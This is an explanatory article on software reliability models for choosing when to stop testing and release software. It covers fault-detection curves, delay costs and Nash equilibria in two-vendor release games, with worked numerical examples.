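# Competitive pressure and the cost of delay in decisions to release software

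## How does a release model decide when to stop testing?

Developers test software before releasing it, but they nearly always release it with some faults. Testing takes time and money, and the last faults are the slowest to find. Faults that reach users also cost money, because the developer has to repair a product that people already depend on. Since about 1980, researchers in software reliability have used models to calculate the best time to stop testing from the costs of testing and failures. The first models considered a single developer without rivals. Later ones added the sales a developer loses by waiting and the possibility that a rival releases first. Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar choice, with more at stake.

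### Faults and how testing finds them

A fault, or bug, is a mistake in the text of a program. A failure occurs when the program runs under conditions that trigger the fault and its output departs from what the customer wanted, as van Pul explains in *A General Introduction to Software Reliability*. A fault can therefore remain in a program for years without doing harm. Testers run the program on many inputs to provoke failures, then trace each failure to its fault and remove the fault. Failures that occur after release are called field failures.

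*Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) uses two real records that show how many faults survive testing. Testers of a database application of about 1.3 million lines removed 328 faults in nineteen weeks. The count eventually reached 358, so about one fault in twelve remained after those nineteen weeks. On a much smaller command-and-control system, testers removed 136 faults in twenty-one weeks, and the total stood at 188 after three and a half years.

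The developer has to decide without knowing that final total. A software reliability growth model is a statistical model of how the number of faults found rises, and the number remaining falls, during testing. A. L. Goel and K. Okumoto published the best-known one in 1979, and developers still use it to judge whether a program is ready, according to *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (Kim, Ryu and Baik, 2025).

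The Goel–Okumoto model rests on a simple idea: the fewer faults remain, the more slowly testing finds them. Let a be the number of faults that unlimited testing would be expected to find, m(t) the expected number found by time t, and b the rate at which testing finds each fault that remains. Then, as *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) sets it out, discovery follows the equation

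dm/dt = b(a − m).

With no faults found at the start, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The curve climbs steeply and then flattens towards a. The expected number remaining is a·e^(−bt), which shrinks by the same fraction in every unit of time. If b is 0.06, it halves about every 11.6 units. These are averages, because the actual count is random. Goel and Okumoto describe it with a non-homogeneous Poisson process, a standard model for random events whose average rate changes over time.

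*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions behind this simplicity: every fault is equally easy to find, that ease never changes, and repair is instant and perfect. Van Pul considers instant, perfect repair unrealistic, along with the independence of faults. He also reports an argument that large faults cause failures sooner than small ones. If that is right, the faults left at the end are the hard ones to find, and a curve fitted to the early, easy discoveries may underestimate how many remain.

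### What it costs to stop at time T

Okumoto and Goel turned the curve into a decision rule in 1980. The release time, T, is the time from the start of testing until the software is released to users. In the notation of *The Software Release Games Revised* (Ito, Dohi and colleagues, 1999), the developer pays for three things.

- Testing itself costs c1 per unit of time, for testers and machines. Up to release that comes to c1·T.
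- Each fault found during testing costs c2 to remove. The expected bill is c2·m(T).
- Each fault found after release costs c3. This is the field failure cost, and the model takes it to be larger than c2. The expected bill is c3·[a − m(T)].

Added together, these give the total expected cost:

C(T) = c1·T + c2·m(T) + c3·[a − m(T)].

In this model, every remaining fault eventually surfaces in use. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate a version in which the software has a fixed life and only faults that surface during that time count. The best release time is the same in both versions, provided it falls before the end of the software's life.

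To find the minimum, consider one more unit of testing. It costs c1. At time T it finds about ab·e^(−bT) faults, and each of them saves the developer c3 − c2, the difference between a late repair and an early one. Early on the saving is large, but it shrinks steadily as faults become scarce. The developer should go on testing while the saving exceeds c1 and stop when the two are equal:

ab·e^(−bT)·(c3 − c2) = c1.

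Solving for T gives the optimum:

T = (1/b)·ln[ab(c3 − c2)/c1].

The one exception is when ab(c3 − c2) is no larger than c1. Even the first unit of testing then costs at least as much as it saves, so the cheapest policy is to release at once.

### A worked example

Suppose a program has a = 34 expected faults and a detection rate of b = 0.06. Testing costs c1 = 1 per unit of time, repairing a fault during testing costs c2 = 5, and a fault in the field costs c3 = 30. At first, testing finds about two faults per unit of time (34 × 0.06 = 2.04). Each fault found saves 25 (30 − 5), so a unit of testing saves 51. The developer should stop when this saving has fallen to 1, the cost of a unit of testing, which happens at T = ln(51)/0.06, or about 65.5. On average, 0.67 faults then remain, and there is roughly an even chance that none do.

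| Release time T | Expected faults remaining | Testing | Repairs in testing | Field failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.00 | 0 | 0 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 30 | 5.62 | 30 | 141.9 | 168.6 | 340.5 |
| 50 | 1.69 | 50 | 161.5 | 50.8 | 262.3 |
| 65.5 | 0.67 | 65.5 | 166.7 | 20.0 | 252.2 |
| 80 | 0.28 | 80 | 168.6 | 8.4 | 257.0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 100 | 169.6 | 2.5 | 272.1 |

The total cost changes little near its minimum. A developer who releases at 50 instead of 65.5 pays only 4 percent more, but users receive about two and a half times as many faults. A fairly weak reason to hurry that the model doesn't include could therefore lead to a much earlier release.

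The stopping time depends heavily on c3, and its size is disputed. Huang and Lyu cite the software engineer Barry Boehm for the rule that a repair in operation usually costs about ten times as much as one in testing. In the example, that would make c3 equal to 50 and put release at about 75. But *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort needed to resolve an issue in a later phase. If c3 were only 10, the developer in the example would stop at about 39 and leave more than three faults. The study measured repair effort, but a field failure can have other costs, such as the customer dissatisfaction that *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (Dalal and Mallows, 1990) includes. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust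 any fixed multiple, but it does not show that c3 and c2 are equal.

### Why the starting number of faults drops out

Put the optimal T back into the expression for remaining faults, a·e^(−bT), and a cancels:

faults remaining at release = c1/[b(c3 − c2)].

In the example this is 1/(0.06 × 25), or 0.67 faults. If the program had started with 68 faults instead of 34, the developer would have tested it for another 11.6 units and released it with the same 0.67 faults, because the savings from one more unit of testing depend on how many faults the program has left, not how many it started with. So in this model, a program that starts with more faults is released later but with the same number remaining, as long as it is worth testing at all.

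Dalal and Mallows had reached the same result in 1988 by another route. They supposed that the developer does not know how many bugs there are at the start and decides each day, as bugs are found, whether to continue. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, a short note that retells their paper under the same title, gives the expected number of bugs left at the stopping time as f/(cμ). This is the same formula in different letters, where f is the cost of a day's testing, c the extra cost of a repair after release and μ the detection rate. The note applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, where finding a bug before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The rule stops testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and about 261 left. That is optimal for those costs, which shows that an optimal release can still contain many bugs if they cost the developer little.

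The developer must also estimate a and b while testing is still going on. Nagaraju and Fiondella's *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model* replays a real record of 397 faults, refitting the Goel–Okumoto curve every 500 time units. The formula first recommended release at 30,500 units, when stopping would have cost 1.208 times the true minimum. Waiting until 51,000 units would have brought the cost to within 0.3 percent of that minimum. This result comes from one record, uses illustrative cost figures and assumes that the software had only those 397 faults. Even so, the formula recommended release too soon, although the calculation included no competitor. Kim and colleagues note that the estimates become unstable when data are sparse or noisy, and that much of the public data used to test such models comes from projects of the 1980s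 and 1990s.

### What the model leaves out

C(T) has no term for revenue, and no separate term for customers who give up or buy something else. The only cost of delay it includes is paying testers for longer. Researchers noticed this omission early. Awasthi and Chaudhary remark that one could include the cost of late delivery in the cost of testing time, and Dalal and Mallows define f to include the lost opportunity. Such delay costs either raise c1 or add a separate term.

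The formula also leaves out competitors. Van Pul mentions the risk that a competitor will release the same product a little earlier, but the formula has only one release date, T, so it cannot represent the competitor's choice of date.

The third omission is loss borne by people other than the developer. The constant c3 is the cost of a fault to the developer, so a user's lost week of work or a bystander's leaked data counts only to the extent that the developer pays compensation or loses business.

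### Three yardsticks for "early"

Because of these omissions, "released too early" can mean at least three things, depending on the date one compares with.

The developer's cost minimum is the value of T that makes C(T) smallest, which is T = 65.5 in the example. It is the easiest benchmark to calculate, but it is a poor guide to what a business wants because it ignores sales.

A firm with no rival maximises profit by considering sales as well as cost. Ito and colleagues write A(t) for the probability that a product released at time t succeeds in the market. This probability is low while the product is full of faults, rises to a peak, and falls as the product becomes dated. If p is the price, the firm maximises p·A(t) − C(t). The best release date always lies between the cost minimum and the peak of A, or at one of them, because waiting improves sales and lowers cost before both dates but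 hurts sales and raises cost after both. If the market in the example were most receptive at time 50, the firm would release between then and the cost minimum at 65.5. It would therefore release before the cost minimum even without a competitor, so a test of whether rivals caused an early release should compare the date with the profit maximum instead.

The social optimum is the release date that minimises the expected loss to everyone affected. Suppose that each field fault in the example costs users and third parties a further 30, which the developer never pays. The full cost of a fault is then 60, the social optimum moves to about 78.7, and about 0.30 faults remain. A developer who stops at its own cost minimum leaves more than twice as many. Its release is undertested, meaning that it has more remaining faults than it would at the social optimum, even though the developer chose the best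 date for itself. But users also lose by waiting for a useful program. If each unit of delay costs them 2, the social optimum falls back to about 60.4, before the developer's own date. Whether the social optimum is earlier or later than the developer's cost minimum depends on the software and the people it affects.

### Equilibrium between two developers

When a vendor has a rival, its best release date depends on the date the rival picks, so it can't find that date by minimising a single cost function. Models of this situation, called release games, look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player has made a choice and nobody could do better by changing only their own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for this by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all of them announced their choices at once. Sometimes no pair of fixed dates passes the test, because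 a rival who can predict a vendor's date does better by releasing just before it. The players may then use mixed strategies, which Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, defined as probability distributions over the available choices. A vendor using a mixed strategy draws its release date at random from a specified distribution. In equilibrium, every date it might draw has the same expected profit, since otherwise the vendor would drop the worse ones.

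An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Holt and Roth describe how American federal appeals judges, each trying to hire law clerks just ahead of the others, ended up making offers two years in advance, when they had only first-year grades to judge candidates by. This is preemption, which means acting earlier than one would like because waiting would let a rival act first.

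## What changes when delay costs sales?

Nobody can buy a program while it is still in testing. The revenue or market position a developer loses by releasing later is called delay cost, or market opportunity cost. The models need only one more term to include it, but choosing that term's size and shape is difficult because the recommended release date depends heavily on both.

### How delay cost entered the models

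Koch and Kubat (1983), in *Optimal Release Time of Computer Software*, objected to the common practice of minimising only the data-processing division's repair costs. They instead weighed costs and benefits for the whole company. Nagaraju and Fiondella credit them with adding a penalty for late release. Their decision rules cover immediate release and release before, at or after the company's deadline.

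All four can arise under a simple penalty. *Optimal Release Policies of Software System with Scheduled Delivery Time* (1986) assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to the time past the scheduled date. In the previous section's worked example, the cost minimum was 65.5. If we add a penalty of 4 for each unit of lateness, the best release time depends on the deadline. If the deadline falls after 65.5, the developer releases at 65.5, before the deadline. If it falls between 38.7 and 65.5, the developer releases on the deadline, because another unit of testing would save less than the 5 it costs once the release is late. If it falls before 38.7, the developer misses it and releases at 38.7, because until then a unit of testing saves more than 5. As before, immediate release is best only when testing is not worth starting.

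*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (Dalal and Mallows, 1988) sets no deadline. It uses a single function, f(t), to combine the cost of testing with the opportunity cost of not having released by time t. If f(t) is curved, its slope at the stopping time replaces the constant f in the rule given earlier. In the simulated program with 1,250 bugs, if four-fifths of f were opportunity cost, removing that part would make testing last about twice as long and leave about 52 bugs instead of 261.

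Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, gave delay a term of its own. They count time from the start of development. Testing starts at P, the product goes on sale at R, and testing ends at S, which may be later than R. The company's total expenditure is

E = Ed + v·(S − P) + [ρ/(λ + ρ)]·w·[n(R) − n(S)] + w·n(S) + g(R).

Here Ed is the fixed cost of development, v is the cost of testing per unit of time, and n(t) is the number of bugs left at time t. Each bug that a customer finds costs w, which includes the damage to the company's reputation. Testers find bugs at rate λ. After release, users also find them, at rate ρ, so users account for a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of the bugs found between R and S. The fourth term adds w for every bug left when testing ends. The last term, g(R), is the opportunity cost of releasing at R. Roy and Bagchi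 assume it rises rapidly, with each unit of delay costing more than the one before.

The company now has two dates to choose. Testing for one more unit of time costs v and catches about λ·n(S) bugs, each of which would have cost w. So testing should end when v/(λw) bugs are left, a number that does not depend on g. Holding back the release for one more unit costs g′(R), the slope of g, but it keeps users away from bugs that testers would otherwise find first. At the best release date the two balance:

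g′(R) = [λρ/(λ + ρ)]·w·[n(R) − n(S)].

Delay always costs something in this model, so the left side is positive. The product must therefore have more bugs at release than at the end of testing, which means testing should continue past release. Delay cost stops growing once the product is on sale, but finding bugs is still worth money.

In Roy and Bagchi's numerical example, development ends at time 5 with 1,000 bugs, and releasing at time R carries an opportunity cost of 7(R − 5)². Without that cost, the product would stay in testing until about 41.9, leaving 25 bugs. With it, the best release time is 23.6 if testing must stop at release, and about 155 bugs remain. If testing can continue after release, the best release time is 16.7, and testing ends at 34.7 with 25 bugs left. The example ignores the cost of issuing patches.

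### The linear case

The effect of delay cost is easiest to see when each unit of delay costs the same amount, d. The developer then minimises C(T) + d·T, so an extra unit of testing costs c1 + d instead of c1. The developer should stop when the saving from one more unit has fallen to that level:

ab·e^(−bT)·(c3 − c2) = c1 + d.

Solving for T gives

T = (1/b)·ln[ab(c3 − c2)/(c1 + d)],

and the expected number of faults at release is

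(c1 + d)/[b(c3 − c2)].

The table gives the results of these formulas for the earlier example, with a = 34, b = 0.06, c1 = 1, c2 = 5 and c3 = 30. The results come from the model and invented inputs, not from observations of what developers do.

| Delay cost d | Release time T | Expected faults remaining | Testing and fault costs, C(T) | Delay cost, d·T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 252.2 | 0 | 252.2 |
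| 1 | 54.0 | 1.33 | 257.3 | 54.0 | 311.3 |
| 4 | 38.7 | 3.33 | 292.0 | 154.8 | 446.9 |
| 9 | 27.2 | 6.67 | 363.8 | 244.4 | 608.2 |
| 50 or more | 0 | 34.00 | 1,020 | 0 | 1,020 |

The number of faults at release is proportional to c1 + d, while testing time falls with the logarithm of that sum. Each doubling of c1 + d therefore doubles the faults and cuts testing time by 11.6 units. At d = 50, a unit of testing costs 51, as much as the first unit saves, so the developer releases at once with every fault still in the program. Awasthi and Chaudhary also note that if testing or delay costs enough, the cheapest plan is to skip testing.

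The size of d depends on whether a delay postpones sales or eliminates them. TechWell's *The Cost of Delay for Not Shipping on Time* (2014) describes a manager who expected a product's sales to build up over a quarter and then continue for about five years. The manager believed that a delay would eliminate sales from the peak rather than postpone them. If that is right, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the delay, and d equals the profit from one unit of time at peak sales. If customers would wait instead, the developer would receive nearly all the same money later and lose little more than the interest on it, so d could be very small for the same product.

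### When delay cost isn't a straight line

A convex delay cost grows faster the longer the delay lasts. *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time* (Saxena, Kumar and colleagues) uses a quadratic cost, a constant times T², taken from *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* (Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob, 2012). In the example above, a delay cost of 0.05T² gives a release time of about 39.0 and 3.3 remaining faults, almost the same result as a linear cost with d = 4.

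The linear and quadratic costs give different results when the program starts with more faults, say 68 instead of 34. Under the linear cost, the developer tests until time 50.3 and still releases with 3.3 faults, because the starting number drops out of the formula for faults at release, as it did without a delay cost. Under the quadratic cost, each extra unit of time costs more as testing goes on, so the developer stops at about 47.8 and releases with 3.9 faults. With a convex delay cost, the number of faults at release therefore rises with the starting number.

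Delay can also cause a loss all at once, when a market window closes. Sun (2002), in *Analysis of costs and delivery intervals for multiple-release software*, gives the example of a shopping platform, whose market value differs greatly before and after the Christmas season. Suppose that missing the season costs a fixed sum and that further delay costs nothing extra. If the window in the example closes at 30, releasing then costs the developer 88 more in testing and faults than releasing at 65.5. A developer that would lose less than 88 by missing the season should still test until 65.5, while one that would lose more should release at 30, with 5.6 faults. No date in between is best, because a developer that has missed the season has no more reason to hurry. Once the loss is above 88, the date the window closes matters much more than the size of the loss, since a loss of 10,000 leads to the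 same release date as a loss of 100.

The developer often does not know the delay cost when it has to decide. Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob allow for an uncertain market opportunity cost and find that their main results still hold, including that expected cost is lower and release is earlier when testing continues afterwards. In the linear model, a developer that learns nothing new before release can use the average. If d is equally likely to be 0 or 8, the best date is 38.7, as if d were certainly 4. If the developer learned the true value in time, it would release at 65.5 when d is 0 and at 28.9 when d is 8, and its expected total cost would fall from 447 to 416. Uncertainty about d is therefore a reason to investigate the market during testing, but not in itself a reason to release sooner.

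### Where the number comes from

Researchers estimate a and b from testing records, but they usually assume the delay cost. Saxena and colleagues fitted their fault curve to real testing data but set the coefficient of the market opportunity cost to 1 without using any sales data. At their recommended release time of about 20.9 weeks, the market opportunity cost makes up about 436 of a total cost of 3,092. Roy and Bagchi took the 7 in their opportunity cost from the numerical example in an earlier paper. These assumed values are fine for demonstrating a method, but a company can't rely on them to decide when to release.

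Companies have trouble accurately estimating how delay affects sales. Sassenburg (2003), in *When can the software be released?*, lists this effect among the things a supplier needs to know, and reports that such questions mostly go unanswered in practice. He studied seven Dutch and Swiss organisations, chosen for their relatively mature development processes, and only one planned to check after release whether the business case had held up. Even careful checking would be incomplete, because a company can't observe the sales it would have made with a different release date. An old estimate is also hard to apply to a new product. Sassenburg reproduces a scheme in which time to market is the top priority while a product is new, and reliability becomes the top priority once it reaches mainstream buyers.

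Estimating also takes time. *An Economic Model for Market Entry Strategies* (Sassenburg and Berghout, 2008) argues that managers have to weigh the value of better information against the cost of getting it, and that in practice they often settle for the first release plan that seems good enough. The paper offers a method for comparing two release plans by their present value, but using it still requires an estimate of the benefit of entering the market early.

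Consultants are more optimistic that firms could calculate the cost of delay. O'Reilly's *Time-To-Market Is Not Free* says that a team can calculate it for each project, and that it may be below $1,000 a day, though much higher for major projects in large companies. But few firms seem to do this. *Price Your Time* (2026) repeats a 2009 estimate by Donald Reinertsen, a writer on product development, that roughly 85 percent of product managers do not know the cost of delay for their projects. The estimate is only a rough indication, because it is old and Reinertsen advocates the calculation. In an article published by Softhouse, he also warns that intuitive estimates of the cost of delay can vary by a factor of 50.

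In the linear example, a range that wide covers most of the schedule. With d = 0.5, the developer releases at 58.8 with one fault left. With d = 25, it releases at 11.2 with about seventeen. Anyone who has already settled on a date can also run the formula backwards:

d = ab(c3 − c2)·e^(−bT) − c1.

To justify release at 50, a manager needs to claim a delay cost, d, of only 1.5. Release at 30 requires a d of 7.4, and release at 10 requires 27. Any date up to 65.5 can be made to look optimal by choosing the right d, so a calculation that favors early release proves little until someone has shown where d came from. A tester who wants more time can similarly exaggerate c3, so a calculation that favors later release needs a source for that value too.

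A moderate exaggeration may also go unnoticed, because it costs the developer little. Suppose the true d is 4 but the developer believes it is 9. Releasing at 27.2 instead of 38.7 raises its total cost by about 6 percent but doubles the number of faults that reach users. Larger errors are expensive. Believing d is 9 when it is actually 0 raises the developer's cost by 44 percent.

It is less clear whether a developer should guess high or low when it is unsure about the cost of faults. *Optimal Software Development*, a model that plans construction, debugging and release together, favours an early release with more errors when competition is strong. It concludes that underestimating the cost of errors may then be better than overestimating it. In the linear example, overestimating is better. With d = 4, a developer loses about 26 by assuming that the extra cost of late repairs is half its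 true value, and about 16 by assuming that it is double. Which mistake is less harmful probably depends on how steeply the delay cost rises.

### The rival's date as a given

All of these models have one decision-maker and treat any rival as part of the market. According to *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective*, Yun and Bai proposed treating the length of a program's life as random, partly because a competing product may become available. In such a model, the competitor's arrival is random and does not depend on what the developer does. A figure for d implicitly rests on the same assumption, because it includes a forecast of the sales that a rival will take, based on when the developer expects the rival to release.

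Suppose two developers both have the costs from the example and no other cost of delay, and whichever releases second loses 30 in sales. The first developer expects its rival to release at 50. Releasing at 49 instead of waiting until 65.5 adds about 10 to the combined cost of testing and faults but avoids losing 30 in sales, so the first developer plans to release at 49. That would settle the date for a single firm facing a fixed market window, but here the rival can do the same calculation. If it expects a release at 49, it would rather release at 48 than at 50, so the first developer has based its plan on a date that its rival will not keep.

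## What happens when two vendors choose release dates against each other?

Zeephongsekul and Chiera (1995), in *Optimal software release policy based on a two-person game of timing*, treat the rival's release date as a choice rather than a fixed date. In a game of timing, each player decides only when to act. The RAND Corporation carried out the first extensive studies of such games between 1948 and 1952, according to *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (2017). The standard example is a duel in which two people walk towards each other, each with a single shot. Waiting makes a player's shot more likely to hit but gives the opponent more time to fire first. A vendor that delays a software release can likewise improve its product's chances, but a rival may take the market in the meantime.

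### The payoffs

Suppose that two vendors are writing programs that do the same job. Vendor 1 releases at time x and vendor 2 at time y. If the market is still open, a program released at time t captures it with probability A(t), the success probability introduced earlier, which rises to a peak and then falls. Capturing the market is worth p, and C(t) is the total expected cost of testing and faults. If vendor 1 releases first, its expected profit is

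p·A1(x) − C1(x).

If vendor 1 releases second, it can sell only if vendor 2's program has failed in the market, which happens with probability 1 − A2(y). Its expected profit is then

p·A1(x)·[1 − A2(y)] − C1(x).

Vendor 2's payoffs have the same form. If both vendors release at the same moment, each receives the lower, second payoff, so the game has no shared markets. In *ソフトウェアリリースゲームにおける最適混合戦略について*, a Japanese paper on mixed strategies in release games, Saito and Dohi (2012) justify this by assuming that the two programs differ so little in quality that customers who have the first gain nothing by buying the second.

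Saito and Dohi also give a numerical example that makes the game easier to follow. Suppose that both vendors have p = 10,000 and

A(t) = 0.055·t^0.4·(1 − 0.0005t).

This probability is 0.28 at time 65, peaks at just under 0.50 at time 571 and falls to zero at time 2,000, when the software's life ends. The costs and detection rate come from the worked example in the first section. Vendor 1 also starts with the same 34 faults, so its cost is lowest if it releases at time 65.5. Vendor 2 starts with 50 faults, and its cost is lowest at about time 72.

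A calculation from these parameters shows that without a rival, vendor 1 would release near 468, where p·A(t) − C(t) reaches its maximum of about 4,290. That is about 400 time units after the vendor's cost minimum, because the chance of success keeps growing long after further testing starts to add more cost than it saves.

### Why fixed dates do not last

Suppose both vendors plan to release at 468. Vendor 1 then expects only about 1,860 because they tie. It would expect nearly 4,290 if it released slightly earlier, so the two vendors begin to undercut each other, as in the previous section's example.

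The undercutting stops at about 80. At that point vendor 1 expects roughly 2,790 whether it goes first or lets vendor 2 release at 80 and then releases at about 430, hoping that vendor 2's program has failed. But if vendor 1 is going to wait until 430, vendor 2 would do much better to release just before 430 than at 80, and then the undercutting begins again. No pair of fixed dates in this example is a Nash equilibrium.

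Fixed release dates can be an equilibrium when the vendors differ enough. Saito and Dohi (2015) prove this in *Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination* for a closely related game in which two players each fire one shot at a target. If one player's best moment comes much earlier than the other's, the slower player may prefer to wait for its own best moment, and risk that the first shot has already won, rather than fire early with poor aim. The faster player has no reason to change its timing either. This reasoning does not apply to two vendors with similar products and markets.

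### Deriving the equilibrium

A vendor with a predictable release date can be undercut, so the vendors need mixed strategies. Suppose vendor 2 draws its date from the range a to μ with probability density f2, which describes how likely it is to release around each date. The aim is to find the density for which vendor 1 prefers no date in the range over any other.

If vendor 1 releases at x, vendor 2 may already have released and captured the market. The probability of this is

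Q2(x) = ∫ A2(y)·f2(y) dy, taken from a to x.

Vendor 1's expected profit is therefore

p·A1(x)·[1 − Q2(x)] − C1(x).

In equilibrium this profit must be the same at every date in the range. At the start of the range Q2 is zero, because vendor 2 never releases before a. The common profit must then be what vendor 1 would earn by releasing at a with no rival in the market:

g1(a) = p·A1(a) − C1(a).

Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

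1 − Q2(x) = [C1(x) + g1(a)]/[p·A1(x)].

Differentiating both sides gives the density:

f2(x) = {A1′(x)·[C1(x) + g1(a)] − C1′(x)·A1(x)}/{p·A1(x)²·A2(x)},

where A1′ and C1′ are the slopes of A1 and C1. Apart from A2, everything in this formula belongs to vendor 1. Vendor 2's own price and costs do not appear, because the purpose of its random choice is to keep vendor 1 indifferent. Vendor 1's density has the same form with the labels exchanged.

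The first term in the numerator comes from the rising chance of success and the second from rising cost. The density is positive while the first term is larger, and it reaches zero at some later date. The range must end by that date because a probability cannot be negative. Its start, a, must be chosen so that the total probability is one.

The next table checks the result for vendor 1. The figures are calculations from Saito and Dohi's parameters.

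| Vendor 1's release date | Expected revenue if the market is open | Chance that vendor 2 has taken it | Expected revenue | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.7 | 2,837 | 0% | 2,837 | 252 | 2,585 |
| 100 | 3,297 | 13.3% | 2,857 | 272 | 2,585 |
| 200 | 4,121 | 28.3% | 2,955 | 370 | 2,585 |
| 300 | 4,578 | 33.3% | 3,055 | 470 | 2,585 |
| 400 | 4,834 | 34.7% | 3,155 | 570 | 2,585 |

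A later release is worth more if the market is still open, but the market is less likely to be open by then. The two effects cancel at every date in the range.

The derivation also shows that every date in the range is earlier than the date vendor 1 would choose alone. At the end of the range, where the density reaches zero, some risk from vendor 2 has built up, so C1(x) + g1(a) is smaller than p·A1(x). The slope of revenue, p·A1′(x), is therefore still greater than the slope of cost, and a vendor without a rival would keep waiting. In this model, competition makes release earlier, and Saito and Dohi (2012) note the same pattern in their numerical results.

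### Two faulty solutions and a repair

In their abstract, Zeephongsekul and Chiera state that a mixed-strategy equilibrium exists. Later work found that their solution often fails because of problems at the two ends of the range.

Each vendor's density depends on the other's costs, so the derivation gives a separate range for each vendor. These ranges differ unless the vendors are alike, but the equilibrium requires a common range. If vendor 2 never released after 400, the risk to vendor 1 would stop growing at 400. Vendor 1 would then have one best date after 400 and no reason to spread its choices over several. Saito and Dohi report that the 1995 solution works only when the parameters that set the two vendors' timing are equal.

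The solution was also hard to compute. Ito and colleagues describe a procedure that guesses one end of the range, calculates the other, and repeats until the density integrates to one and falls to zero at the right place. For some parameters, the procedure finds no solution.

In *Software Release Games*, Dohi, Teraoka and Osaki (2000) called this a "fatal problem" and proposed a different silent strategy. A year earlier, a paper by Ito and the same three researchers had shown how it works. The range ends at the peak of A(t), or at the earlier peak if the vendors' peaks differ, and any leftover probability goes on that date. The only unknown is the start of the range, so the strategy is much easier to calculate.

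The density formula gives a negative number near the peak. At the peak the slope of A is zero, so the numerator reduces to −C1′(x)·A1(x), which is negative whenever cost is rising. In the numerical example, cost rises from about time 70 and the peak is at 571. The calculated density is negative from about 421 to 571. Ito and colleagues assume in one of their lemmas that the density is never negative, which is false in this example.

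In their 2012 paper, Saito and Dohi correct this by giving both vendors the same range of release dates. The range starts at the later of the two calculated starting dates and ends when either density first reaches zero. Shortening a vendor's range can leave its total probability below one, in which case the remainder becomes a lump of probability on the final date. Only one vendor can have such a lump. If both did, they would sometimes tie, and each would gain by releasing slightly sooner.

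Their proof needs two conditions:

- The lump must be large enough to deter waiting. After the final date the rival is certain to have released, so a vendor that waits a little longer faces no further increase in risk. The chance of losing the market to the lump has to outweigh what the vendor could gain by this.
- C(t) + g(a) must not be negative at any date. This fails only if releasing at the start of the range would lose more than the whole cost of the project at some date, so it rules out little.

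The first condition holds easily in the example. By calculation, vendor 2 places a probability of about 0.6 percent on the end of the range, and its density would have reached zero within half a unit. But the condition need not hold for every pair of vendors. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games* (Saito and Dohi, 2020) likewise establishes equilibria for the silent and noisy games only "under some parametric conditions".

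### What rivalry does in the example

Calculations from Saito and Dohi's parameters put both vendors' release times between about 65.7 and 421.5, and vendor 1's expected profit at 2,585. Vendor 1 releases at about 131 on average, and half of its releases come before about 107 because the earliest times in the range are the most likely. Without a rival, it would release near 468 and earn about 4,290. Competition brings its average release forward by about 337 time units and reduces its expected profit by about 40 percent.

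These effects are large, but they have little to do with testing. The range begins almost exactly at vendor 1's cost minimum of 65.5, so whichever date vendor 1 draws, it has already done all the testing that saves it money. Releasing at the cost minimum would leave 0.67 faults on average, compared with about 0.15 in equilibrium and practically none if it waited until 468. Nearly all the time vendor 1 gives up would have been spent waiting for a more receptive market.

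Vendor 2 has about an 11 percent chance of releasing before its cost minimum of about 72, and it is never more than about six units early. At the very start of the range, it would release with 0.97 faults instead of 0.67. So rivalry in this example mostly reduces waiting, and cuts only a little useful testing.

That result depends on the numbers, because the start of the range and the cost minimum are close here only by coincidence. The start of the range depends mainly on the shape of A(t), not on the costs of testing. If p were so large that costs hardly mattered, the range would start at about 83 whatever the detection rate. The cost minimum, however, depends heavily on how quickly testers find faults.

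Halving the detection rate to 0.03 moves vendor 1's cost minimum from 65.5 to 108 and vendor 2's to about 121, but it moves the start of the equilibrium range only to about 72. Vendor 1 now has a probability of about 47 percent of releasing before its own cost minimum. If it releases at the start of the range, 3.9 faults remain on average, compared with 1.3 at the cost minimum. When testing finds faults this slowly, competition removes a good deal of testing that would have saved more than it cost.

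### When each vendor can see the other release

The game so far is silent, meaning that neither vendor can see whether the other has released. In a noisy game, each vendor sees the other's release as soon as it happens. Zeephongsekul and Chiera called their game noisy, but Ito and colleagues point out that it is silent, because neither vendor can react to what the other does.

In a noisy game, a vendor's strategy specifies when it will release if its rival has not yet done so, and what it will do if the rival goes first and fails. Dohi and colleagues consider two responses to that failure. The follower waits either for the date that maximises its own profit or for the date when A(t) peaks. For vendor 1 in the example, these dates are about 468 and 571.

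*Two Person Games on Sale in Which the Price Fluctuates with Time* (Teraoka and Hohjo, 2008) studies a simpler game that shows how much visibility can matter. Two farmers hold the same crop. Its price, v(t), rises until time m and then falls. When one farmer sells, the price of the other's crop drops at once to a fraction r of what it was. Each farmer can guarantee at least r·v(m) by waiting for the peak, even if the other sells first. So neither will sell before date a, when v(a) = r·v(m).

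If the farmers cannot see each other's sales, they randomise between a and m, and the probability that a farmer has sold by time x is

F(x) = [1/(1 − r)]·[1 − v(a)/v(x)].

Suppose that the price rises steadily from 50 to 100 over ten weeks and that r is 0.7. The earliest date is then week 4, when the price reaches 70. Each farmer sells at some time between weeks 4 and 10, with an even chance of selling by about the middle of week 7. If they can instead see each other's sales, both plan to sell almost immediately after week 4. One does, and the other then waits until week 10. The expected price is about 70 for each farmer in both cases, but when sales are visible, the first sale usually comes earlier and the second later.

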